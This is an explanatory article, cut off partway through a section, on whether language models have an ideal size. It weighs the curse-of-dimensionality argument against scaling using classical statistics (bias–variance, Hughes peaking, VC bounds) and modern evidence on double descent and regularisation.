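# Is there an ideal size for a language model? The curse-of-dimensionality argument against scaling

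## What the argument claims

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. It uses a neural network, which is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs text through the formula and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The text goes in as tokens, which are word fragments, short words and punctuation marks. The number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, describe much of a training run. "Model size" means N.

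Developers test the trained model on text they kept out of training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. The average penalty is called the test loss, and lower is better. Text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have some test loss, which is called the irreducible loss.

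The test text has to be separate from the training text because a model can overfit, which means it fits accidents of the training data and becomes less accurate on new data. A model with enough parameters can memorize a passage word for word, including its misprints, and score almost perfectly on it. Memorizing the misprints doesn't help the model predict the next passage and may make its predictions worse.

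Test loss often falls along a smooth curve as models, training texts and computing budgets grow. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. In a deep-learning lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker describes them as predictions of how a model will behave if its size or its computing budget doubles. The ideal-size argument is a reason to expect that enlarging the model will, at some point, no longer pay. It runs as follows:

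1. Each learning problem has a model size beyond which test error rises or stops falling.
2. The curse of dimensionality explains this: each added parameter is an added dimension, and each added dimension needs far more data.
3. Predicting text is a learning problem of this kind.
4. So larger language models will stop helping.

This wording is a reconstruction. Parts of the argument appear in online discussions, but it is hard to find a full written statement by someone who believes the argument.

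The claim that every problem has an ideal model size is, by itself, a generalisation from experience. It has a respectable basis in the bias–variance trade-off, the balance between a model too simple to fit the truth and one too sensitive to its sample. The appeal to the curse of dimensionality is meant to turn that generalisation into a law. If the data needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, then no training method can get around that requirement, and there is no need to wait for results from the next model.

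Even if all the premises are granted, the conclusion also requires knowing roughly how large the ideal size is and whether it depends on D, the quantity of data. If L(N) is the test loss of a model with N parameters, an ideal size is a number N* such that L(N) is at least L(N*) for every N above N*. The premises don't establish the value of N*. Developers passed a billion parameters long ago, and an N* of a billion billion would have no bearing on any model that anyone plans to build. The premises also don't establish whether N* is the same for every D. It may depend on D, in which case more data would change it and it would not be a permanent ceiling.

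### Three meanings of "dimension"

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for difficulties that appear when a problem has many variables. Covering a line of length 1 with points 0.01 apart takes about 100 points. At the same spacing, a square takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, and a ten-dimensional cube takes 100^10, or 10^20. If a learner needs an example near every input it might be given, the number of examples it needs therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

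One possible meaning of "dimension" here is the number of input variables, the separate measurements that make up a single example. A black-and-white photograph has one per pixel. For a language model, the inputs are the tokens it can process at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or roughly 10^4,699, possible passages of 1,000 tokens, and any training text covers only a negligible fraction of them.

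Real data, however, does not fill the space. Suppose someone photographs a cup on a turntable with a million-pixel camera. Each picture has a million input variables, but only the angle of the cup changes, so a few hundred photographs cover every case reasonably well. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of independent directions in which the data varies, which is one here. Text has structure too, since nearly all of those 10^4,699 token strings are gibberish that nobody will ever write. How small the intrinsic dimension of text is remains a separate question. For a learner that can exploit the structure, the intrinsic dimension is the number that matters, because the examples need to cover only the region where data occurs.

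The parameter count is a dimension in another sense. A model with N parameters has N numbers to set, so each possible version of the model is a point in an N-dimensional space. But the training examples are not points in that space and do not have to cover it. Training follows one path through the space, from a starting point to a finished model.

The premise about the curse mixes these meanings. Each added parameter adds a dimension to the space of possible models, but the claim that each added dimension needs far more data is about the space of inputs, and even there it holds in full only if the data spreads out into the new dimension. Applying that claim to parameters gives an absurd result. If each parameter had just ten possible settings and every combination needed an example, a model with 100 parameters would need 10^100 examples, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.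 Statisticians routinely fit models of that size to a few thousand observations.

The number of inputs is easy to confuse with the number of parameters because the two rise together in the simplest models. A linear regression has one coefficient for each input variable, so adding a variable also adds a parameter. Statisticians also describe a pattern in the number of inputs, called the Hughes phenomenon, that looks much like an ideal size. With a fixed number of training samples, a classifier's accuracy rises at first as variables are added, then declines past some point. Some writers call this pattern the "curse of dimensionality".

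In other models, the number of parameters differs from the number of input variables. A curve of the form y = a + bx + cx² + …, up to the ninth power of x, has ten parameters but one input variable. Doubling the number of layers in a language model roughly doubles its parameters but does not change the input text.

A defender can repair the premise by dropping the curse of dimensionality and claiming only that more parameters give a model more room to overfit. This claim is reasonable, and it may be what many people have in mind. But it is weaker, because it involves no exponential growth and whether it holds depends on the model, the data and the training method.

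### Four conclusions that people run together

"Scaling will stop working" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

| Conclusion | Test loss as N grows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models get worse | Rises past some size | Larger models with lower test loss |
| Larger models stop improving | Levels off above the irreducible loss | Continued falls in test loss at larger sizes |
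| Larger models improve too slowly to be worth the cost | Keeps falling, but by less for each added parameter | Gains that repay the extra spending |
| Larger models improve but never reach general intelligence | May fall all the way to the irreducible loss | A scaled-up system that matches people across the range of intellectual work |

The ideal-size argument, if sound, supports the claims that larger models get worse or that they stop improving while their loss is still above the irreducible loss. The second claim needs that qualification because every model's loss must level off as it nears the irreducible loss, where there is nothing left to learn, and a flat curve there would mean that scaling had succeeded. Complaints about cost assume that larger models keep improving, so they are hard to reconcile with an ideal size. Doubts about general intelligence are compatible with almost any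 scaling curve.

The best-known evidence for scepticism about scaling is a survey result that concerns only general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. It received 475 responses, about two thirds from people at universities and about a fifth from students (AAAI, 2025). The most widely reported figure was 76%, the share who thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn as well as people can. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described this as a judgement on scaling up large language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* came closer to the survey's wording,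 which was about scaling up current AI approaches in general. It is unclear whether the 76% is a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer. AAAI reports that about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems.

A respondent could think that every larger model will predict text better than the last and still belong to the 76%, so the survey isn't evidence for or against an ideal size. The press coverage makes this easy to miss because it mixes different claims. The Live Science headline is about human-level intelligence. In the article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 have been "incremental and expensive", which is a point about cost. Some respondents say that benchmark scores have reached a plateau, which is a claim that improvement has stopped. They also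 pointed to the absence of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, five months after the survey came out.

Some of the people who most doubt that scaling can lead to general intelligence accept that it works. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes researchers who believe that human minds have some basic ingredient that training a transformer (the standard design for language models) on text cannot reproduce. Some blame the design, and others blame the way developers train it. Neither complaint implies that a model can have too many parameters.

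### Where the argument appears

The closest thing to an active debate about ideal size is a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. The post above it, *parameters are like pixels*, compares a network's parameters to the pixels of an image. More pixels allow a larger or more detailed picture, but a 100-megapixel camera with a bad lens still takes bad photographs. By this analogy, the parameter count limits how complex a structure a network can hold, but how well the network uses that capacity depends on other things, such as the amount and quality of its data. The post calls "more parameters = better model" a misconception. This is a mild form of scepticism, in which extra parameters may be wasted but do no harm.

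One commenter went further and argued that excess capacity harms performance. According to the comment, a network with many parameters can memorise a small training set until it scores 100% on that set and 0% on the test, whereas a smaller model "is forced to learn the underlying structure" and so generalises better. Larger models would then need much more training data just to match smaller ones. The 0% is surely an exaggeration, but the reasoning is a clear statement of the overfitting argument, which does not rely on the curse of dimensionality. Since the harm is tied to small training sets, the best model size would rise with the amount of data.

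Another commenter replied that this is "empirically false" because, on a fixed data set, perplexity on test text goes down as models get larger. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the test loss; a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) The commenter cited a chart in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, where the larger models do better at around 10 billion training tokens. If the chart is as described, it is direct evidence against the claim, because it holds the data constant and varies only the model size.

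The commenter who replied agreed that larger models call for more data, in the sense that a developer with more computing power does best to increase both the model and the data set. But the commenter wrote that larger models have the advantage at least while the number of tokens is reasonably close to the best number for the computing budget. The original worry could still apply to a model vastly too large for its data, which is roughly the small-training-set case that the first commenter had described. The two may have disagreed more about which situation language models are in than about the facts.

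Longer collections of arguments against scaling leave out the ideal-size argument. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, by Joar Skalse, tries to collect as many reasons as possible to doubt that developers can reach general intelligence by more or less just enlarging existing methods. It lists ten, from the poor record of past predictions about AI to the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge when they learn new things. None of the ten is that a learning problem has an ideal model size, and none relies on the curse of dimensionality. Skalse expected to have missed some arguments and asked readers to supply them, so the omission proves little by itself.

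The closest argument on the list points to the opposite conclusion, because its example keeps improving with size. Skalse imagines a program that stores all its training text in a lookup table and predicts the next word by returning whatever followed the same passage before. Given enough data and parameters, this program would eventually reach any level of performance, up to the limit set by the inherent unpredictability of text. It would need so much of both that nobody considers it a practical route to general intelligence. Skalse concludes that the rate of improvement is what matters, since eventual improvement is easy to promise. Another item on the list compares scaling to building a ladder to the moon. This comparison is a reason to doubt that scaling will reach its goal, but it assumes that each added length takes the climber higher.

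The argument might also have surfaced in interviews with AI researchers. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them, most picked at random from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, and later published 83 of the transcripts through the "AI Risk Discussions" website. About a fifth of the participants thought humanity would never build AGI, most often saying that they could not see it coming from current progress in the field. That is a judgement about where the research is heading and involves no limit on the useful size of a model.

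## The case for an ideal size from classical statistics

Decades of statistical theory support the premise that every learning problem has an ideal model size. Statisticians often had only a few hundred examples to learn from, and with so few, a model with too many adjustable numbers can predict very badly.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this theory to neural networks. They argued that a network flexible enough to learn almost anything needs a prohibitively large training set, and that faster computers would not make up for a lack of examples. They judged the networks of their day "largely inadequate for difficult problems" in machine perception and thought that designers would have to build the right assumptions into a network before training it. Someone arguing for an ideal size today could use most of this reasoning.

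### Bias and variance

Suppose a model has to predict a number y from an input x, such as a flat's rent from its floor area. Flats of the same area have different rents, so no prediction is right every time. If the penalty for an error is its square, the best prediction is g(x), the average y for that x. The scatter of y around g(x) is noise that no model can remove, like the irreducible loss in predicting text.

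Nobody knows g(x), so the model has to estimate it from a training set. Call its prediction f(x). Another training set of the same size would have led to a somewhat different f(x), and f̄(x) stands for the average prediction over all the training sets that chance might have supplied. The model's error then has two parts:

f(x) − g(x) = [f(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − g(x)]

Now square both sides and average over training sets. Squaring produces a cross term, which is twice the product of the two brackets. The second bracket is the same for every training set and the first averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. This leaves

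average of (f(x) − g(x))² = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the right value. The second is the variance, which measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another. If the right value is 10 and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 7, 8 and 9, the average prediction is 8, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is ⅔. The squared errors are 9, 4 and 1, and their average is 4⅔, the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

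Geman and colleagues ask, "How big a network should we employ?" They measure size in hidden units, the sub-formulas between a network's input and its output. A network with one hidden unit can produce only a few shapes of curve, so it will probably have a large bias. A network with very many can fit every training point exactly, including the noise, and its predictions may then depend heavily on which points it was trained on. If the bias falls quickly at first and then slowly as hidden units are added, while the variance keeps rising, their sum forms a U-shaped curve, and the ideal size is at its lowest point.

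In linear regression, the variance due to extra parameters is easy to calculate. When a statistician fits N coefficients to n examples by least squares, the variance, averaged over the training inputs, is σ²N/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Each coefficient therefore adds σ²/n to the variance, whether or not it is useful. Suppose the squared bias is B/N for some constant B. The sum of squared bias and variance, B/N + σ²N/n, is lowest at N = √(Bn/σ²). If B and σ² are both 1, the best number of coefficients is 10 for 100 examples and 100 for 10,000 examples. Using more coefficients than this makes predictions worse, which agrees with the premise, but the best number rises with the amount of data and falls with noise.

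The decomposition holds for models of every size, but it doesn't determine how bias and variance change as a model grows. Variance does keep rising in least-squares regression while there are fewer coefficients than examples, but the evidence for networks was less clear even in 1992. Geman and colleagues trained networks with up to 24 hidden units on sets of 200 handwritten digits, after flipping a fifth of the pixels at random to make the task harder. As they expected, bias fell and variance rose with size, except that variance dipped in the largest networks. The largest had about 6,400 parameters, or 32 for every training example. Geman and colleagues suggested that the dip occurred because they had stopped training early, at the point where each size of network had its lowest error.

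### Adding measurements

Engineers who built classifiers, programs that sort objects into classes, faced a similar trade-off when they chose how many measurements to take. *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers* (Hughes, 1968) is the standard reference and gave the Hughes phenomenon its name. In Hughes's model, the measurements place each object in a cell. Two yes-or-no measurements make four cells, and five make 32. The classifier counts the training examples of each class in each cell and assigns a new object to the class that seems more likely in its cell. Hughes averaged the classifier's accuracy over all possible problems of this kind, treating every set of cell probabilities as equally likely.

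For a fixed number of training examples, average accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of cells increased. *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers* (Duin, 1978) reprinted Hughes's figures for two equally common classes. The best number of cells was 3 for 10 training examples, 8 for 100 and 23 for 1,000. Five yes-or-no measurements create 32 cells, which is more than the best number even for 1,000 examples.

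Part of the reason is that many cells contain no training examples. Duin illustrates this with two classes that never overlap, each spread evenly over half of the cells, so perfect classification is possible in principle. But with m training examples of each class and c cells, a classifier that resolves ties in favour of the first class has an expected error of ½(1 − 2/c)^m. With ten examples of each class, the expected error is zero for two cells, 17% for 20 cells and 45% for 200, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

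But Hughes's derivation has a flaw. Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, traced the peak to comparing models that are not comparable. As the pattern-recognition website 37steps explains, Hughes treated all cell probabilities as equally likely at each number of cells, so his 20-cell problems were a different collection from his 10-cell problems. But taking one more measurement of the same objects doesn't change how the earlier measurements are distributed.

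If the larger set of measurements includes all of the smaller one, the peak can in principle be avoided. A classifier can give the new measurement a weight of zero, so the best rule for the larger set does at least as well as the best rule for the smaller. Duin showed that the average error has no peak if the designer knows how the problems are distributed and makes the best use of that knowledge. Designers seldom know this, and the peak can return with a cruder method. In one of Duin's calculations, with a single training example per class, the average error of a classifier that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities rose from 33.3% with two yes-or-no measurements to 37.0% with three. On the same problems, the error fell from 27.8% to 23.1% for a classifier that made the best use of the known distribution.

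Peaking is real, even though Hughes's model of it is flawed. According to 37steps, people have observed it many times, and Duin cites cases in the classification of hand-printed numerals and human skeletal remains. But Hughes's numbers are a poor guide to where the peak will fall in any of these cases. Hughes warned that they were averages, and that the best achievable accuracy on any particular problem would be higher or lower.

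### Trunk's example

Trunk (1979), in *A Problem of Dimensionality*, gave a cleaner demonstration, in which each new measurement adds information to the old ones. Two classes are equally common, and each object has k measurements, or features. Within each class, the features are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. The i-th feature has an average of +1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other, so later features carry less information about the class. The symbol μ denotes the list of values 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on.

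If the designer knows μ, the best classifier multiplies each feature by its μ_i, adds the results and picks the "plus" class when the sum is positive. For an object from that class, the sum has mean H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k and variance H. The classifier misclassifies the object when the sum is negative, and the probability of this equals the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √H. H grows without limit as k increases, though only about as fast as log k, so the error tends to zero. It is 16% with one feature, 1.1% with 100 and 0.09% with 10,000.

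Now suppose the designer has to estimate μ from n training examples. The natural estimate is an average of the examples, with the signs reversed for those from the "minus" class. Each estimated component is then off by a random amount with a variance of 1/n. The classifier's sum still has an average of H, but its variance rises to (1 + 1/n)H + k/n. The last term, k/n, is the accumulated error from k separate estimates. Jain, Duin and Mao, in *Statistical Pattern Recognition*, give the resulting probability of error as the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

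H / √((1 + 1/n)H + k/n)

This treats the sum as normally distributed, which is a good approximation when there are many features. As k increases, the numerator grows like a logarithm and the denominator eventually grows like a square root, so the ratio shrinks to zero and the error tends to 1/2. The classifier ends up guessing, even though every feature it uses is informative. The formula gives these values:

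| Training examples | Best number of features | Error at that number | Error with 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 7.0% | 38% |
| 100 | 156 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 1,000 | about 1,350 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| μ known exactly | no limit | – | 0.09% |

As in linear regression, each feature here adds one parameter to estimate, so k is both the number of input variables and the number of parameters. People who worked mostly with such models had little reason to distinguish the two. Jain and colleagues attribute peaking to the increase in unknown parameters as features are added, and they say in a footnote that they will not distinguish peaking from the curse of dimensionality. Jain and Raudys discuss peaking with the number of features and peaking with the number of neurons together.

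This history helps explain the second step of the ideal-size argument, which treats each added parameter as an added dimension, but Trunk's example does not support that step's claim that the data needed grows exponentially. In the example, going from 10 training examples to 100 raises the best number of features about sevenfold, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it almost ninefold, so the data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The working rule that Jain and colleagues report, at least ten training examples per class for each feature, also makes the data needed proportional to the number of features. The exponential requirement in their review applies to a naive lookup table, which divides the space of inputs into cells and needs examples in every cell.

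### Capacity bounds and model selection

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis gave a more general version of the case by measuring how flexible a family of classifiers is. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. A straight line can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways, as long as the points are not in a row, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3.

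Suppose the VC dimension is h and there are n training examples. In one standard form, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that

test error ≤ training error + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80) / n)

The guarantee holds for any problem in which the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. With 10,000 examples, the added term is about 0.10 for a VC dimension of 10 and about 0.63 for a VC dimension of 1,000. As the family grows, training error usually falls and the added term rises, so their sum often forms another U-shaped curve.

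But this U-shaped curve shows an upper bound on the test error, and the bound can rise while the error itself falls. For example, a classifier that makes no mistakes in training and has a VC dimension of 1,000 is guaranteed a test error of at most 63%. That limit is worse than tossing a coin, and the true error could still be 2%. Jain and colleagues say that such bounds were at first too conservative to be of much practical use, although they later helped in developing support vector machines, a type of classifier. Duin compared a different upper bound with calculated errors and found the same kind of gap. As the number of examples grew, the excess error shrank roughly exponentially, while the bound on it fell much more slowly. The bound described the worst case, which Duin thought highly improbable in general.

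Vapnik advised choosing capacity to suit the data. His *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* contrasts minimising the training error alone with structural risk minimisation, which also takes capacity into account. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991) describe the method as tuning a classifier's capacity "to the available amount of training data". They add that capacity depends on the inputs and the learning algorithm as well as on the classifier's structure. Capacity can also differ greatly from the parameter count. For example, a classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension.

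Model-selection rules go further than bounds because they estimate the error itself. The best known is the criterion that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed in the 1970s, which selects the model with the lowest 2N − 2 ln L. Here N is the number of parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the training data. Dividing by 2n, where n is the number of training examples, gives the average training loss plus N/n, in the same units as a language model's test loss. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the expected gap between training and test loss is 0.01. An extra parameter is worth having only if it lowers the training loss by more than 1/n.

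Akaike's rule can therefore give a reason to expect that a larger model will do worse, which a bound cannot. The rule assumes that there are many more examples than parameters and that the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, so it doesn't cover a network with more parameters than examples, or one whose training stops early. Doubling the number of examples also halves the penalty for each parameter, so the rule will often select a larger model when there is more data. Cross-validation, which tests the model on each example after training it on the others, doesn't use the formula, but it too selects a size only for the data set at hand.

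### What the best size depends on

The best size for a network can depend as much on the noise in the data as on the amount of data. Geman and colleagues trained networks on sets of 100 points to say whether a point in a rectangle lay above or below a wavy line. When the labels were exact, a network with 15 hidden units (61 parameters) did best. They then made the labels unreliable by labelling each point according to where it fell after a random shift. A network with a single hidden unit (5 parameters) now did best, although the line, the number of examples and the training procedure were the same.

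The best size also depends on how the model is trained. In the experiments with handwritten digits, a network with only four hidden units reached its lowest test error after about 100 training steps. With more training, its test error rose while its fit to the training data kept improving, even though its parameter count stayed the same. 37steps reports a similar effect in Trunk's example, where scaling down the later, weaker features so that they carried little weight removed the peak and lowered the error with many features. This remedy requires knowing which features are weak, which is rare in practice. Trunk's peak therefore reflects a lack of that knowledge, and a designer who has it can keep all the features.

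The effect of adding features also depends on the type of model, even on the same data. With 25 training examples per class, 37steps compared three linear classifiers on Trunk's problem. The simplest, which assigns an object to the class with the nearer average, beat the other two at every number of features because the classes differ only in their averages. The error of another, Fisher's linear discriminant, spiked sharply at 50 features, when the number of features equaled the total number of training examples. Researchers now connect such spikes with double descent, in which test error falls a second time as a model grows.

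None of these results gives an ideal size set by the problem alone. Such a size should remain even with unlimited data, but in Hughes's and Trunk's examples the optimum then disappears, and the best number of cells or features has no limit. Some problems do have a natural size. If the true relation between two variables is a straight line, a polynomial needs only two coefficients to describe it. With unlimited data, a third coefficient does no harm, but it can't reduce the error because only noise is left.

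## The case that larger models do no harm

A network can ignore an extra hidden unit by giving its output a weight of zero, just as a classifier can ignore an extra measurement. The best parameters for a larger network are therefore at least as good as the best parameters for a smaller one. When a larger network does worse in practice, training has found worse parameters than it could have.

Supporters of the view that larger models do no harm accept that test error often follows the U-shaped curve of the bias–variance trade-off, but they attribute the curve to particular fitting methods, especially those with too little regularisation (any training measure that discourages overfitting). Their best-known evidence is double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a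 model can fit its training data exactly.

### Why error peaks and then falls

Least squares with two data points is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the true value of y is always 1, but the measurements are slightly off. The first training example has x = 1 and a measured y of 1.1. The second has x = 1.1 and a measured y of 0.9.

A model with one parameter, y = a, can't fit both measurements, so least squares takes their average, 1, which happens to be right. A model with two parameters, y = a + bx, is at the interpolation threshold. It can fit both measurements, but only with y = 3.1 − 2x. The line has to be steep because the two inputs are so close together, and at x = 3 it predicts −2.9, far from the correct value of 1.

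We can now add a second input, z, which is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. The model y = a + bx + cz has three parameters and only two measurements, so infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly. The steep line is still one of them, with c = 0. A common rule is to choose the setting with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. This gives roughly y = 0.48 + 0.50x + 0.12z. At x = 3 and z = 0 it predicts about 2, so the error falls from 3.9 to about 1. The third parameter, c, lets the model fit the noise with a small adjustment, whereas the two-parameter model needed a steep slope.

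The one-parameter model is still the best of the three, so a second descent doesn't always reach a new low.

In this example the inputs happened to be close together. With random inputs, the same problem appears whenever the number of parameters, N, is close to the number of examples, n. Nakkiran (2019) explains why in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. Each example is a list of N input values. When there are already almost N examples, the list for a new one is mostly a combination of the earlier lists, with only a small remainder that is new. The model has to use that remainder to match the noise in the new measurement, which requires very large parameters. When N is much larger than n, each example differs from the others in many ways, so small parameters are enough.

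Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the parameters step by step in the direction that reduces the error. In least squares, if all the parameters start at zero, it ends at the smallest-norm solution, so nobody has to impose the smallest-norm rule separately.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Researchers had seen such peaks in particular models since 1989. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and argued that it was general. In their clearest experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, keeping the first layer at random values and adjusting only the second. Test error followed a U-shaped curve up to 10,000 parameters, where the network was useless as a classifier. Beyond that size, the error fell again, eventually dropping below the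 bottom of the U. The norm of the parameters also peaked at the threshold and then fell, as the smallest-norm explanation predicts.

They also fitted two curves to ten points, one with 40 random features and one with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the one with 4,000 features was much smoother, and its norm was about 159, compared with about 695 for the other.

When training adjusts both layers, the threshold depends on the number of classes as well as the number of examples. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, Belkin and colleagues found it at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Multiplying examples by classes in the same way gives a threshold of around a billion parameters for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in about a thousand classes. Many ImageNet networks were smaller than that, and Belkin and colleagues thought the classical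 U-shaped curve was the better guide for them. If the same calculation holds for language models, the threshold for one trained on trillions of tokens is far above any model's actual size, and the second descent can't be the reason that larger language models do better.

The following year, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks that practitioners were using (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019). They trained image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In some runs they added label noise by replacing a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones. They trained for thousands of passes through the data and used no weight decay (a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero) except when testing regularisation.

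On CIFAR-100, test error peaked even with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, it only levelled off near the threshold, but adding label noise produced a peak. Changes that made the training data harder to fit, such as more label noise or more examples, moved the peak towards larger models.

These results led them to define a network's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that its training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, so a network can pass through the threshold without gaining parameters. Some of their large networks did this, and their test error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. They hypothesized that increasing effective model complexity helps when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may hurt when the two are close. They acknowledged that they had no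 precise definition of "close".

The models in the study most similar to language models were six-layer translation transformers of varying width. One set learned to translate German into English from about 160,000 sentences, and another learned to translate English into French from 200,000. In both sets, test loss peaked at an intermediate size even without added label noise, so some larger transformers did worse than smaller ones.

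More data could hurt too. Loss was generally lower with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, but the peak in loss moved towards larger models, because fitting more sentences takes a larger model. Transformers of certain sizes were past the peak for 4,000 sentences but close to it for 18,000, so they did worse with more data.

Least squares behaves the same way. In Nakkiran's example with 1,000 parameters and a little noise, the error above the unavoidable minimum is about 0.19 with 900 examples, 1.0 with 990 and 0.01 with 2,000. Going from 900 to 990 examples raises this error about fivefold because it brings the model close to the threshold.

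People running a serious project would avoid this if they could. Nakkiran and colleagues found that most of these effects disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment. The one exception was a family of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which still had a peak in test error.

### Removing the peak

A small penalty corrects the steep line in the two-point example. Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters, where the statistician chooses λ. With λ = 0.1, the two-parameter model becomes roughly y = 0.52 + 0.43x. It now predicts 1.8 at x = 3 instead of −2.9, with the same number of parameters and the same data.

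Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that in one family of problems the best choice of λ removes the peak completely. In their set-up, y is a weighted sum of many independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, plus noise. A model of size N is a ridge regression on N random combinations of those inputs. With the best λ at each size, the expected test error never rises as N grows. The proof holds for any number of examples and any set of true weights.

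For a simple version, suppose there are 2,000 equally important inputs and a model of size N uses N of them. The inputs together account for a variance of 1 in y, and the noise adds 0.01. The inputs that a model leaves out act as further noise, so its total noise is s = 1.01 − N/2,000. With n examples and no penalty, the test error is approximately

sn/(n − N) when N is below n, and

sN/(N − n) + (N − n)/2,000 when N is above n.

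The errors below are for 1,000 examples. A model that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average would have an error of 1.01.

| Parameters | Test error with no penalty | Test error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 900 | 5.6 | 0.84 |
| 990 | 52 | 0.82 |
| 1,100 | 5.1 | 0.80 |
| 1,500 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With the best λ, every increase in size improves the results. But someone who tested only the unpenalised models with up to 990 parameters would conclude that extra parameters are disastrous. The true noise is tiny here, so the peak in error comes almost entirely from the inputs that the models leave out, which is why a peak can appear even when every label is correct.

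The theorem depends on the new parameters being about as useful as the old ones. Suppose only one input matters, the smallest model already uses it, and the next 999 inputs are irrelevant but have the same variance. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the best ridge regression on the one useful input has an error of about 0.0001 above the minimum. The best ridge regression on all 1,000 inputs has an error of about 0.90, which is hardly better than ignoring the inputs. The penalty is the same for all parameters, so it shrinks the useful one along with the rest. Even a perfectly tuned λ therefore doesn't make every kind of extra parameter harmless.

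In experiments on real images, Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuning removed the peak for networks with a random first layer. They also tried weight decay on five-layer image classifiers that had a clear peak on CIFAR-100. With the best weight decay at each size, test error was "largely monotonic", meaning it almost always fell as the networks grew. The best amount of weight decay differed between sizes, so a developer who tunes it on a small network and reuses it on a larger one may still see the larger one do worse.

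Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) proved a more general theorem in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. Unlike the 2020 theorem, it doesn't require all directions in the data to be equally important. It applies to random-feature regression, which is ridge regression on the outputs of a random first layer, much like the networks in Belkin's main experiment. If λ is set to its best value at each size, test error falls as the number of features or the number of examples grows, so an infinitely wide network does best.

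The proof assumes that training adjusts only the last layer, that the error is squared error, and that every new feature is a fresh random draw from the same source as the old ones, which rules out the example with 999 irrelevant inputs. It also replaces certain functions of the data with random normal variables. Simon and colleagues didn't prove that this replacement is always valid, but their formulas closely matched experiments on real data, even with fairly small networks.

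Their analysis also shows a limit to what extra size can achieve. They break the target into separate patterns and give each one a learnability between 0 and 1, roughly the fraction of the pattern that the model captures. The learnabilities can't add up to more than the number of features or the number of examples, whichever is smaller, so once there are more features than examples, the data sets the limit. Adding features still helps, because it makes the network a less noisy copy of the infinitely wide one, but the error levels off at the infinite network's error. In this set-up, larger models never do worse than smaller ones, but with fixed data the gains from extra size eventually become negligible.

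### Why a larger model might prefer simpler solutions

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a professor at New York University, makes the most general case that size is harmless. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that a model should be able to represent almost anything but prefer simple solutions. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias. A hard bias, such as a limit on the number of parameters, rules out complicated solutions even when they are needed to fit the data.

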